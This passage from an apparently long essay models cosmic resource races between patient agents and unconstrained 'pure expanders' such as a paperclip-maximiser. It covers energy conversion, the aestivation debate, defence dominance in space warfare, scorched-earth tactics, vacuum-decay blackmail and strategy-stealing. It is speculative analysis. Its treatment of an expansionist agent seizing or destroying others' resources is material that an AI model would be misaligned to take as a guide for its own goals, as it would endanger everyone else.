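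The agent might also stop racing earlier, because it expects to get less from what it wins. The stopping rule from the previous section can take account of this. Let e_home and e_far be the efficiencies with which the agent can convert nearby and distant stars. It should burn a nearby star to win M distant ones only if

M × (e_far / e_home) > 1.

If conversion is equally wasteful everywhere, the two efficiencies cancel and the agent should race as hard as before. If distant stars are worth half as much to the agent as nearby ones, M has to be greater than 2. Losses that fall mainly on distant holdings can therefore give the pure expander a larger share.

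### Starlight and slow decay

Stars keep shining while their owner waits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star radiates away about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. An estimate reported in *Ratio of energies radiated in the universe through accretive processes and nucleosynthesis* comes to 0.06%, because a tenth of a star's mass undergoes fusion, which releases 0.6% of that tenth as energy.

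Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, put the characteristic brightness of galaxies today at 34 billion Suns, and expect ours to still be as bright as 10 billion Suns in a trillion years. The Sun loses 7 trillionths of its mass per century by shining. At the same rate for its brightness, a galaxy between these two brightnesses would lose between 70 and 230 million solar masses over the 100 billion years of the growth phase. For a galaxy of 250 billion stars averaging 0.7 solar masses, this is 0.04% to 0.13% of the stars' total mass.

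Losing escaped starlight hardly matters to an agent that can turn any kind of matter into energy, but it matters more to one that can use only fusion. Matter fresh from the Big Bang is about three-quarters hydrogen, and fusing all of that hydrogen would release about 0.53% of the total mass as energy. For an agent limited to fusion, the escaping starlight would amount to between 7% and 25% of all the energy it could ever have obtained. The agent could avoid most of this loss by collecting the light or taking the stars apart. That work would not slow the race if done in regions too far behind the frontier to affect it.

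Galaxies lose matter in other ways too. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that about 2.5% of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, where it can still supply energy but can't serve as building material. Winds of gas may carry off up to 4% of a large galaxy's matter, and collisions between galaxies throw out gas and stars. Preventing a collision would mean changing a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second, which would use about 0.1% of its mass even with a perfect engine. More than 95% of that mass is dark matter, so an agent that could use only ordinary matter as fuel would use up roughly 2% of the galaxy's ordinary matter.

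Slower kinds of decay come much later. Adams and Laughlin expect the smallest stars to burn for about 10¹³ years, and galaxies to fall apart between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ years from now. Protons, if they decay at all, would do so after 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ years. The growth phase is practically over within 10¹¹ years, so an agent that waits for it to end exposes its holdings to almost none of this decay.

### How much energy a kilogram can give

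An agent's method of extracting energy makes a far larger difference than starlight does. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, lists the fraction of a fuel's mass that various processes release as energy:

| Process | Share of mass released as energy | Compared with hydrogen fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 0.000000018% | 1/40,000,000 |
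| Splitting uranium | 0.09% | 0.13 |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.71% | 1 |
| Dropping matter into a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 8 |
| Dropping matter into a black hole that spins very fast | 32% | 45 |
| Letting a black hole evaporate | 100% | 140 |

Matter that falls towards a black hole usually spirals inwards through a disc, heats up and radiates energy before it falls in. Matter can orbit closer to a spinning hole, so it radiates more energy. The spin also stores energy, equivalent to as much as 29% of the hole's mass.

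Evaporation releases all of a black hole's mass-energy, but the rate depends heavily on the hole's size. Gurses gives a lifetime of about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for a one-kilogram hole, which would release its energy as an explosion. Adams and Laughlin give 10⁶⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years for holes left by stars and galaxies. An agent that wanted steady power would have to make holes of intermediate size and keep feeding them.

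The kind of matter an agent can use is just as important. For a civilisation that expands at 99% of light speed, Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the mass within reach is dark matter, 14% is thin gas between galaxies, and less than 1% is stars and planets. They think dark matter might serve as fuel, though nobody could build anything out of it.

### Taking the fleet apart

At the end of the race, some of the agent's matter will be in probes, launchers and weapons. The energy used to launch them is gone, and was already counted as burned in the earlier sections. Recycling the machines takes little energy. Breaking every chemical bond in a kilogram of diamond, one of the most strongly bonded materials, takes 66 million joules, according to *Space races*. That is less than a billionth of the energy in the kilogram's mass, and about a ten-millionth of what a kilogram of hydrogen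 would release by fusion.

Building something useful from the pieces may take far more than that. Chip factories are among the heaviest users of energy per kilogram of product today. Gurses puts the primary energy used to make one advanced silicon wafer at 11.6 billion joules, and a wafer weighs about an eighth of a kilogram. If an agent used that much energy per kilogram to rebuild everything it owned, it would use about a millionth of the energy in its mass. If fusion were its only source of energy, it would use about 0.014% of its mass as fuel.

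The agent might need to keep some of the weapons if others could still attack. But unless it has turned a large part of its territory into weapons, the loss from rebuilding is one of the smallest it faces.

### When holdings lose touch with each other

Once the expansion of the universe has separated the groups of galaxies, nothing that happens in one group can affect another. Whether this is a loss depends on what the agent wants.

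Suppose one agent wants as many happy lives as possible. A happy life in one galaxy is no worse if people in another never hear of it, so this agent loses nothing when its territory breaks up. A second agent wants to build a single mind, as large as possible, whose parts can all draw on what the others know. Unless this agent can bring its matter together before the territory breaks up, it can use only the matter in one group of galaxies, and the rest is worthless to it.

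The second agent's loss is enormous, because the mass within reach is about 69,000 times that of one supercluster (a cluster of galaxy clusters), based on estimates by Sandberg and colleagues for expansion at 99% of light speed. The loss may be even larger, because their supercluster is 100 million parsecs across and *Space races* expects those that hold together to be smaller than about 20 million. Communication would also be slow, since a message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster of 100 million parsecs.

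Many goals lie between these extremes. Suppose the value an agent gets from a connected group grows as the group's mass to the power a. If dispersal divides its holdings into n equal groups, their total value changes by a factor of

n × (1/n)ᵃ = n^(1 − a).

When a = 1, as for the happy lives, dispersal doesn't change the total value. If the 20 billion galaxies within reach all belonged to groups the size of ours, n would be about 360 million. With a = 1.1, the agent would then lose 86% of the value, even though larger groups would be only slightly better per kilogram. When a is below 1, dispersal increases the total value. For example, an agent that wanted many independent cultures might prefer that none of them could ever influence another.

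### Bringing matter home

An agent with a connected project could try to gather its distant resources before they drift out of reach. Sending a galaxy's matter home requires using some of it as fuel. Even with a perfect engine, only 58% of the mass could be sent back from a galaxy receding at half light speed, and 23% from one receding at 90% of light speed. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that 35% of the mass across all distances would arrive if every galaxy's matter could be sent now. But somebody has to travel to each galaxy first, and by then the galaxies are receding faster. This cuts the figure to 7.7%, and nothing arrives from farther away than about 8.2 billion light-years.

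Even 7.7% is around 2,700 times the mass of their supercluster. However, the estimate leaves out the fuel needed to slow down on arrival and assumes that dark matter and thin gas can power the journey. If they can't, the amount collected falls about a hundredfold.

Dispersal can therefore change the outcome of the race. More than four-fifths of the reachable universe is too far away to contribute to a connected project. A patient agent with such a project has no reason to burn resources to claim those galaxies, so a pure expander could take them unopposed. If the two would otherwise have split the reachable universe evenly, the pure expander would end up with about 92% of it.

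By its own standards, the patient agent loses nothing by this, except that it may have to live beside a much more powerful neighbour. It might still want the distant galaxies in case it is wrong about its values. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation can't renegotiate its plan once its parts have lost contact, so it may make sense to leave room for other goals from the start.

### The case for waiting until the universe is colder

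So far, waiting has either left the agent worse off or made no difference. Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could bring a huge gain. They suggest that alien civilisations may be "aestivating" (sleeping through a hot summer), which would explain why nobody has seen any.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. An energy store of size E_total can therefore pay for at most

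N = E_total / (kT ln 2)

erasures. If the temperature halves, the same energy pays for twice as many.

Computers can avoid most of this energy loss by not erasing most of their intermediate results. But correcting errors and clearing memory for new data still use energy, so an agent that wants to compute as much as possible eventually runs out.

The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the cosmic microwave background, now at about 2.7 K. Its temperature is inversely proportional to the scale factor a(t), which will grow exponentially, so the number of erasures per joule will too. This growth ends after about 1.4 trillion years, when the background will have cooled to 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the temperature of the very faint radiation that the cosmic horizon gives off. One joule is enough for 3.8 × 10²² erasures today and would be enough for about 3.9 × 10⁵² then. The ratio of the two is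 the claimed gain of 10³⁰.

On these figures, Earth's mass could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today. An agent would also gain far more by waiting to use one supercluster than by settling everything within reach and using it immediately.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a computer's waste heat warms it. If a computer has a fixed size and radiates into much colder surroundings, its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses. Using 10,000 times as much power makes it ten times hotter, so a given store of energy allows only a tenth as many erasures. An agent that had to compute quickly, perhaps because it feared an attack, would therefore get fewer erasures from its energy, though the number would fall by a smaller factor than the power rose.

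Sandberg and colleagues also consider a more realistic machine working at 10⁻⁸ K. Below that temperature, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The background will cool to 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years. Starting early still means giving up a large gain, since waiting until then would be roughly 270 million times better than today.

### One bit for one bit

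Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the hypothesis gets the physics of computation wrong because an agent that erases bits uses up negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy, or disorder, and the maximum entropy it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

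They built a simple model to find out where the original argument went wrong. It has a memory full of random bits, a store of energy, a machine that erases bits and a background that gradually cools. The store can do a great deal of work but can't absorb any entropy. The entropy from the memory therefore has to go into the background, so Landauer's formula applies at the background's temperature. Waiting for the background to cool then lets the machine erase more bits with the same energy, as Sandberg and colleagues said.

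The real universe is full of things that can absorb entropy. Take two equal blocks of matter, one at 600 K and the other at 300 K. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasing machine, which puts the memory's disorder into the cooler block. This can continue until both blocks are at 450 K. The number of bits erased by then is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max their entropy at the end. If warming each block by one degree takes 1,000 joules, this comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the background doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent would erase no more bits this way by waiting a trillion years.

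Nor does it give up anything later by starting now. No heat has escaped, and the blocks still contain all their energy. Once they are at the same temperature, the only difference left to exploit is the one between them and the background. At that point waiting does pay. If C is the heat capacity of the store, T_R its temperature and T the temperature of the background, the store can pay for

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

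further erasures.

Suppose the store is at 300 K and the background cools from 3 K to 0.03 K. An agent that uses the temperature difference immediately gets about 94 units of C/(k ln 2), and its store drops to 3 K. If it then uses each new difference as soon as it appears, it gets almost nothing more. Each small step yields an amount proportional to the square of the temperature drop, so dividing the cooling into more steps makes the total smaller. An agent that waits until the background reaches 0.03 K gets about 9,990 units, more than a hundred times as much.

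Even then, the agent may not have to wait. Bennett and colleagues suggest it could trap some of the background radiation in a large insulated box. This gives it a second store at a different temperature from the first, and it can run its engine between the two. As long as the radiation stays in the box, the agent can still benefit from the colder background later. It can repeat this until it runs out of matter for boxes.

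The reply concludes that waiting is worthwhile only when the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The same applies to goals unrelated to computing, such as rearranging a galaxy as a work of art, if friction limits them. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that computers waste less when they run slowly, which he takes as a reason to start as early as possible. A civilisation would also need to stay active to watch for attackers.

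### What is left of the 10³⁰

The reply removes the reason for staying idle, so aestivation fails as an explanation for why we see no aliens. It has much less effect on the total computing a patient agent can do, because almost all of that computing would still happen at the end. In the example with the two blocks, the energy left over at 450 K could in principle power about 3.5 × 10⁵⁸ erasures at the final temperature of the background, compared with 1.2 × 10²⁵ from evening out the blocks.

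An agent that wants this late gain must keep its heat from leaking away in the meantime. Energy that escapes as starlight or ship exhaust can't contribute to that gain. Burning a star for speed therefore loses more than the star's present usefulness suggests. But the extra stars the agent acquires by doing so would bring the same late gain, so the stopping rule doesn't change.

The falling background temperature gives the agent another reason to expand. Bennett and colleagues note that matter with no useful energy left is still worth having, because it can insulate a store or hold radiation. In this case, an agent that wants to compute has reason to expand, as does one that only wants to spread.

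The late gain may not be real. The reply treats the background as an endless sink, but a limited region contains a limited number of photons, and exchanging heat with them gets slower as they thin out. Insulation is also imperfect, and atoms have a finite size. Bennett and colleagues say that such complications could undermine their own conclusions as well as the original ones.

Part of the gain may also already be available. Large black holes are much colder than the cosmic background, and Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that they might serve as heat sinks. By the standard formula, a black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. An agent that dumped its waste heat into one would get about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many erasures per joule as one that radiated it into today's sky.

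Gurses accepts both cold sinks and stocks of orderly matter as ways to dispose of entropy, and derives a limit that applies to both. A civilisation confined to the region within one cosmic horizon could never perform more than about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in total.

### The conversion factor for different goals

The table combines these losses for several goals. Each figure compares what the agent gets with what it would get if it could use the same matter perfectly and in one place.

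| Goal | What limits it | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Happy lives anywhere, with matter fully convertible into energy | Escaping starlight | about 99.9% |
| Happy lives anywhere, powered by fusion | Energy released by fusion, less escaping starlight | 0.4% to 0.5% |
| Monuments made from stars and planets | Most ordinary matter is thin gas | about 5% of ordinary matter |
| One connected project in a single supercluster | Dispersal | 0.0015% |
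| One connected project, with matter brought home | Distance and fuel | up to 7.7% |

The factor for lives powered by fusion looks very low, in large part because it is measured against a perfect engine that may be impossible to build. The factor is also the same for every star of a given kind, so the agent should race as hard as it would with a better engine. The two connected projects differ because their losses depend on where the matter is.

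These figures all measure matter or energy, not value. The late gain belongs in the table only for goals that depend on erasing bits and can wait. Sandberg and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether physics limits how much value a kilogram of matter could hold, as it does for information. Without an answer, we cannot work out how many happy lives a star could support, or whether a colder universe would support more.

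## Can resources be kept once growth has stopped?

Every figure in the last table assumes that the agent still holds its matter when it converts it. Taking a neighbour's matter is usually a poor way to grow while there are unclaimed galaxies, but it is the only way once they run out. A patient agent can be content with what it has by then, but a pure expander will still want more, and it will still own all the launchers, ships and factories it built to claim galaxies.

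Converting stars to support happy lives makes the patient agent's position worse, because those stars no longer support its defences, while the pure expander has no competing use for its own. If the patient agent converts first, it will be weaker than a rival still at full strength. If it waits for the rival to disarm, it may wait forever. If it matches the rival's weapons, it keeps its galaxies but never gets to use them for happy lives.

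Carlsmith describes the same problem as an arms race. If an agent can't keep locusts out with a small part of its resources, it has to build up an arsenal, and no treaty will limit the race because locusts love building weapons.

Whether resources can be kept once growth has stopped depends on whether attack or defence takes less effort. Many people who have thought about the question expect defence dominance, meaning that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident of this, and he seems surprised by their confidence.

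### Shooting at another galaxy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) made the most detailed case for defence dominance in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, in which each side controls all the energy of its galaxy and neither has any technology left to invent. The attacker's weapons are lasers, fast missiles and invasion ships.

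A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Beren thinks a whole galaxy could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. That would supply the energy needed to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, which looks like a slip.)

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that beams spread out. The radius of the spot is about

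1.22 × λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the array that sends the beam. With infrared light of one micrometre and arrays 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would be nearly 60 million kilometres across. This weakens the laser much less than it seems to. At 10³⁵ watts, even that beam would destroy the Earth in about six hours, and an array two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would shrink the spot to the size Beren had in mind.

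Aiming is the harder problem. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets are easy to hit because their orbits are predictable. But a habitat that changes its speed by 100 metres a second, in a direction the attacker can't guess, could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of its expected position when the beam arrives. The output of an entire galaxy, spread over a region that large, would be less than a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth. Such an attack would also target only one habitat, and the defender might have billions.

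Missiles can steer as they get closer, so they can hit moving targets. They are slower than light, though, which gives the defender a warning of up to

L/v − L/c.

A missile launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed would arrive about 278,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99%, the gap is about 25,000 years. It falls to 136 years at a Lorentz factor of 96, the highest that Sandberg's needle-shaped probe could reach without melting, but launching a missile that fast takes 73 times as much energy per kilogram as launching one at 90%. The defender may have only hours of warning unless it notices the launch or spots the cold, dark missile on its way.

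Once the defender has found the missile, it can push it off course with lasers or burn out its sensors, and almost any miss is harmless because space is so empty. The critic says this is harder than Beren suggests, and estimates that pushing a million-tonne missile 100 kilometres aside would take around 10²⁰ joules if it were one light-hour away and travelling at 90% of light speed. But launching that missile would take about 10²⁶ joules, so even by the critic's estimate the defender uses roughly a millionth as much energy as the attacker. An attacker could still overwhelm the lasers with swarms of small missiles and decoys, and Beren expects such attacks to come in waves lasting millions of years.

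Invasion ships face the greatest difficulties. They must carry fuel for braking, and a ship that brakes with a rocket points its exhaust straight at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years, which could reveal the attack. A magnetic sail would save the fuel but would also glow. The surviving invaders must then build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defenders already have one. Beren thinks invasion makes sense only after a long bombardment.

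The critique ultimately agrees that defence probably wins across such distances. Its best objection is that Beren assumes two sides of equal strength, which favours his result.

### What it costs to be hard to hit

Beren compares attacking a dispersed civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog." To defend itself this way, the civilisation can't keep anything important around stars or in the centre of its galaxy. It has to mine its stars for hydrogen and spread its population over billions of habitats that keep changing course, with spare factories and sensors hidden in the dark.

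The fog is a poor place to pursue some goals. Beren notes that large minds work faster when their parts are close together, but a dense cluster is vulnerable to lasers. The connected project from the previous section would suffer most. Energy is also a problem, because black holes are among the richest sources and anyone with a good telescope can predict where the largest one in a galaxy will be. Beren advises using it anyway, sending the power elsewhere, and being ready to lose the plant.

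A reply in the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk similarly argues that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets, because they can't dodge quickly enough. Defence could then require few weapons but still greatly reduce what the agent gets from its resources, since it would rule out the best ways of using them. In the product from the first section, this loss would lower conversion efficiency, even though a rival caused it.

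A civilisation can't wait until it sees an attack coming to take precautions. A laser beam gives no warning before it hits, and the arrays that fire such beams also have peaceful uses, such as sending power between stars, so seeing an array doesn't prove that an attack is planned.

### How large must the defender's advantage be?

Others have reached the same conclusion as Beren, mostly with less argument. Hanson assumed that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering it, even when the invaders are very patient, though seeds might still fight over newly occupied places. In a 2026 video, the podcast host Rob Wiblin retells Beren's analysis without adding new physics and concludes that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it.

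The only explicit probability comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on Carlsmith's talk. Greenblatt puts the chance of defence dominance "in most respects" at perhaps 80%, which is an informed guess with no calculation behind it, and infers that letting locusts do as they please might lose about 20% of the value of the future. Asked for the reasoning, Greenblatt briefly gave the argument from distance, that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of what they are worth.

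It also leaves open how large defence's advantage has to be. Suppose taking a galaxy uses up ρ times the resources the attacker gains. An attacker that wants to end up with more will attack only if ρ is less than 1. Beren and Wiblin therefore expect even a paperclip-maximiser to leave its neighbours alone, since a war would leave it with fewer paperclips. A pure expander that wants to hold as much as possible would not attack either, for the same reason.

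One that enjoys the burning might not. It could go on attacking at a loss until it had nothing left, using each captured galaxy to help pay for the next attack. If it starts with k times as much as its neighbour, it can take a fraction

k / (ρ − 1)

of the neighbour's holdings before it runs out, or everything if this comes to 1 or more. When the two start level and ρ is 11, the neighbour loses a tenth. When ρ is 2, it loses everything, although every single conquest cost the attacker twice what it gained.

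Size matters here too, as the critique suspected. Against a rival nine times as large, the patient agent loses everything unless ρ is above 10. It might well have such a neighbour if it had left the distant galaxies to the pure expander because it had no use for them. (Much of that neighbour's territory would be too far away to help in the war.)

Agents other than pure expanders might also attack at a loss. In an interview with Wiblin, *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and has a neighbour that causes it. The civilisation would want to remove its neighbour's resources even if it gained none itself. Wiblin thinks an attacker with a specific demand like this could often get what it wants with smaller losses by negotiating.

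### Scorched earth

A defender can also leave an invader little to win. *Space races* assumes that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could waste its holdings before an invader reached them. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders whose goals have nothing to do with resources.

Scorched earth would help even against an attacker that doesn't mind losses, because it denies the attacker resources for its next attack. If the defender ruins each galaxy it is about to lose, an attacker of equal size can take only 1/ρ of the defender's galaxies. If ρ is 2, the defender keeps half of them instead of none.

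A defender's threat to ruin a galaxy it has already lost is fairly believable, because the defender gives up nothing more by doing so, unless it would rather a rival use the galaxy than nobody. Carrying out the threat would be terrible if people lived there.

A civilisation may also be unable to get rid of its resources fast enough. Letting a star like the Sun shine for 278,000 years, the longest warning above, would remove only about 2 parts in 100 million of its mass. The civilisation needs a much faster method, such as dropping matter into black holes, and must have it in place before the enemy sets out. Sandberg assumes some such technology is available.

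### An arms race in numbers

In the economics paper *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) uses "anarchy" to mean a situation in which everyone can seize and defend resources and no higher authority keeps order. Each party divides its effort between production and fighting. Anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into either a state with no structure or a hierarchy.

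Hausken (2016) groups this model with a 1997 model by Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos. In both, effort spent on production creates the wealth, and only effort spent on appropriation affects who gets it. *The theory of contests*, a survey, opens with the simplest rule for dividing a prize, which is that each side's share equals its share of the total fighting effort. The toy game about a second galaxy used the same rule.

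We can apply it to two neighbours after growth has ended. Each holds a stock R, turns an amount a of it into arms, and has R − a left over. A fraction θ of what is left over is open to seizure, and the two divide that part in proportion to their arms. The first neighbour ends up with

(1 − θ)(R − a₁) + [a₁ / (a₁ + a₂)] × θ(2R − a₁ − a₂).

Suppose both are patient agents with the same arms, a. If one of them adds a unit of arms, its larger share of the exposed resources brings it θ(R − a)/(2a). It gives up 1 − θ/2, because it would have kept the safe part of that unit and won back half of the exposed part. The two amounts are equal when

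a = θR/2.

If all of the stock is exposed, each side puts half of its stock into arms. If only a tenth is exposed, each side puts in 5% of its stock. Both would be better off if neither armed.

Now one neighbour is instead a pure expander that turns its whole stock into arms. If θ is above one half, the patient agent's best reply is to turn a fraction √(2θ) − 1 of its own stock into arms. Otherwise, its best reply is not to arm.

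| Share of output exposed (θ) | Arms when both are patient | Each patient agent keeps | Best reply to a pure expander | Patient agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 22% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% | 0 | 90% |

(All figures apart from the first column are percentages of the agent's original stock.)

When all its holdings are exposed, a patient agent keeps only a third as much next to a pure expander as it would next to another patient agent. When a tenth are exposed, it keeps about a twentieth less. So a patient agent has more to gain from making its holdings hard to seize than from being good at fighting over them. If we apply Greenblatt's 80% to the bottom row and the other 20% to the top row, the agent can expect to keep about 75%. That is close to the comment's own estimate, though the match depends heavily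 on which rows we chose.

The model favours the patient agent in some respects. For example, the agent fights only one war. If the pure expander's weapons survive and it takes a tenth of what remains in each war, the patient agent has 35% left after ten wars and 12% after twenty. If a round trip between here and Andromeda takes five million years, there is time for 30,000 exchanges in 150 billion years. To keep 90% of its resources through all of them, an agent could lose no more than about four millionths in each. But if wars use weapons up, the pure expander in the bottom row uses its whole stock to win a tenth of its neighbour's, so it can't do that often.

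The model also fixes θ in advance. In practice, an agent that gave up its sensors and lasers would have much more than a tenth of its holdings exposed. The zeros in the table therefore mean that an agent has no arms beyond those needed to keep θ low.

The model also assumes that shares are exactly proportional to arms. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares rules based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts with rules based on the difference. An unarmed side loses everything exposed under a ratio rule, even to an enemy with a single missile, but keeps some of it under a difference rule. Ratio rules can also reward arms more strongly than the one used here. If doubling an agent's arms multiplied its odds by four instead of two, two patient agents would each put two-thirds of their stock into arms when everything was exposed, and about 9.5% when a tenth was.

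In the model, fighting destroys nothing and nobody has allies. Destruction would leave less to win, which should discourage an attacker that wants resources, but it wouldn't help the loser. Allies could help a great deal. Beren and Wiblin both point out that a war between galaxies would be visible to everyone else, and several patient neighbours might act against a pure expander before it reached them, though news of the war would take millions of years to arrive.

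### Destroying what cannot be seized

Resources that are easy to defend against theft may still be hard to defend against destruction. Hanson acknowledged that long-distance weapons able to destroy an oasis might be practical even where invasion was not. Participants in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk worried about chain reactions, in which an attacker triggers supernovae or makes stars and planets collapse into black holes, though the worst case is vacuum decay.

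Physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, enough energy in one place might tip a small region into a lower state. The region would then grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with no warning. The essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that we live in such an unstable vacuum at around 90%, and the chance that anyone, even with the resources of a galaxy, could trigger its decay on purpose at around 25%. The 25% estimate combines a 10% chance of doing it through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, with a 16% chance through quantum gravity. A participant in the online discussion put the possibility of something like vacuum decay at about 40%.

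Setting off the decay gains nobody territory, but another participant described a case where it might still be useful to a pure expander. Suppose one agent wants to use its resources quickly and its neighbours want to use theirs slowly. If the first agent sets off the decay inside its own region, the region's outer shell survives for a while before the bubble arrives. The shell is now worth little to the patient neighbours, so they are less likely to fight over it. A patient agent has the most to lose from a bubble because nearly everything it cares about is still to come. That also exposes it to blackmail by anyone who cares less about the future.

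Sandberg calls vacuum decay only a local problem, since space expands too fast for a bubble to reach everything. The damage depends on when the bubble starts. On Ord's figures, one that started here today could destroy the whole of our reachable universe, while one that started in 30 billion years could spread about 3 billion light-years and destroy 0.6% of that volume. One that started in 60 billion years could spread only about 500 million light-years, so it would take at least 36,000 bubbles to destroy the whole volume. The danger is greatest early, while agents are still racing to expand. After that, the number of agents able to start a bubble matters more, and there could easily be more than 36,000 if every galaxy had its own ruler.

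### Rivals near and far

In the interview, Sandberg concludes that war is unlikely on some scales and more likely on others. Everything in Earth orbit is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous there. Someone on Mars has months to avoid a missile from Earth. Once civilisations learn to cross interstellar space easily, solar systems may become vulnerable again. A war across a galaxy might take too long to organise, though he is unsure and thinks it depends partly on physics. He expects peace on the largest scales because everything is drifting apart.

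Beren also thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller inside a galaxy. If the attacker is ten light-years from the habitat that can change its speed by 100 metres a second, the attacker's information is only 20 years old when the beam lands. The habitat must then be within 63 million kilometres of its expected position. The light of a single star like the Sun, spread over that whole region, would be more than 20 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. An attacker could therefore destroy the habitat with the light of one neighbouring star, whereas an attacker in Andromeda could not do so with the light of that whole galaxy.

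Cosmic expansion eventually makes war between groups of galaxies impossible, starting with the most distant groups, because weapons launched too late never arrive. If two rivals are a billion light-years apart, neither can hit the other with anything launched more than about 50 billion years from now. By roughly 150 billion years from now, even neighbouring groups are safe from each other. A patient agent with a whole group to itself could keep up its defences until then and convert its resources once other groups can no longer attack it.

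The danger never goes away within a galaxy group. Andromeda and the Milky Way, the two sides in Beren's war, belong to the same group and will never drift apart. Gravity will eventually merge most of the galaxies in a group, so rivals that began millions of light-years apart could end up in the same galaxy, where defence is weakest.

It therefore matters a lot whether a group has one owner or several. If two equally fast neighbours divide space along a flat border, only about 0.05% of the reachable universe lies within 5 million light-years of that border, and almost every group falls entirely on one side. Random differences in arrival times would change this by giving each side some of the galaxies almost everywhere. If a coin toss decided who got each of the 55 or so galaxies in a group like ours, one side would have practically no chance of winning them all. Ownership can also be split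 within a galaxy. If a latecomer lands 1,000 years after its rival and still gets 40% of the stars, the two share that galaxy as permanent enemies.

An agreement to divide the sky before launch would therefore save fuel and leave the two sides facing each other across a single border instead of inside every group.

### Does early conversion invite attack?

A patient agent that can't count on peace might prefer to use its resources before someone else takes them. This affects a rival's reasons for attacking in two ways.

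Using resources early leaves less to steal. Suppose an invader would have to spend resources equal to 0.8 of a galaxy's value to capture it, so an attack is worthwhile. If the owner has already used half of the useful energy, the invader would spend 0.8 to gain 0.5, and an invader that wants resources will leave the galaxy alone. This deters invaders as scorched earth does, but the owner benefits from what it used. It works only for goals that consume energy. An invader can't undo a happy life that someone has already lived, but it can take apart a monument for its matter with almost no effort.

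Conversion may also make the galaxy easier to take. If it used up defences and halved the resources needed for an invasion to 0.4, attacking would be worthwhile again. The agent should therefore convert in an order that lowers the value of the loot faster than it lowers the resources needed to attack. For example, it could start far from the border and leave sensors and lasers until last. None of this helps much against a rival that attacks regardless of the loot.

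Early use can also cost an agent whatever it would have gained by waiting for a colder universe, as *Space races* warns. Suppose that waiting would multiply the value of an agent's holdings by G, and that the agent has a chance S of still having them at the end. Waiting is better if

S × G > 1.

When G is 1, any risk of seizure is a reason to convert at once, unless converting would provoke the attack. The last section's more cautious estimate was a gain of about 270 million after 270 billion years. For that gain, an agent should be willing to wait if its chance of losing everything is below about 7 in 100 billion each year. The chance could easily be higher if it shares a galaxy with a pure expander.

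## Which goals can wait, and will the plan to convert survive?

So far we have assumed that the patient agent can do anything its rival does and that it keeps its original goal throughout. A paperclip-maximiser comes close to fitting this description, because it doesn't need any paperclips until the race ends and doesn't care whom it hurts before then. Most people would be more constrained. They want the people alive today to be safe, they refuse to do certain things even to win, and they would like time to think before doing anything irreversible.

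Carlsmith lists ways such goals might handicap an agent, and his list overlaps heavily with Christiano's eleven ways that strategy-stealing might fail. The table sorts their points by what the agent loses. "Speed" means the agent travels more slowly or starts later, and so usually ends up with less. "Share" means it loses resources in some other way.

| What holds the agent back | Who lists it | What it costs |
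|---|---|---|
| It won't lie, cheat or steal | Carlsmith | Share |
| It objects to suffering or tyranny as a means | Carlsmith | Speed or share, depending on what the harsh method achieves |
| It has fragile humans to protect | Both | Share, mainly through threats |
| It wants to reflect before acting | Carlsmith | Speed, if it delays the launch |
| It avoids risks that a reckless rival accepts | Christiano | Speed |
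| It spends resources on other things today | Christiano | Speed |
| Its goal is harder to build into machines or institutions | Christiano | Speed |
| Rivals can threaten to ruin everything | Christiano | Share |
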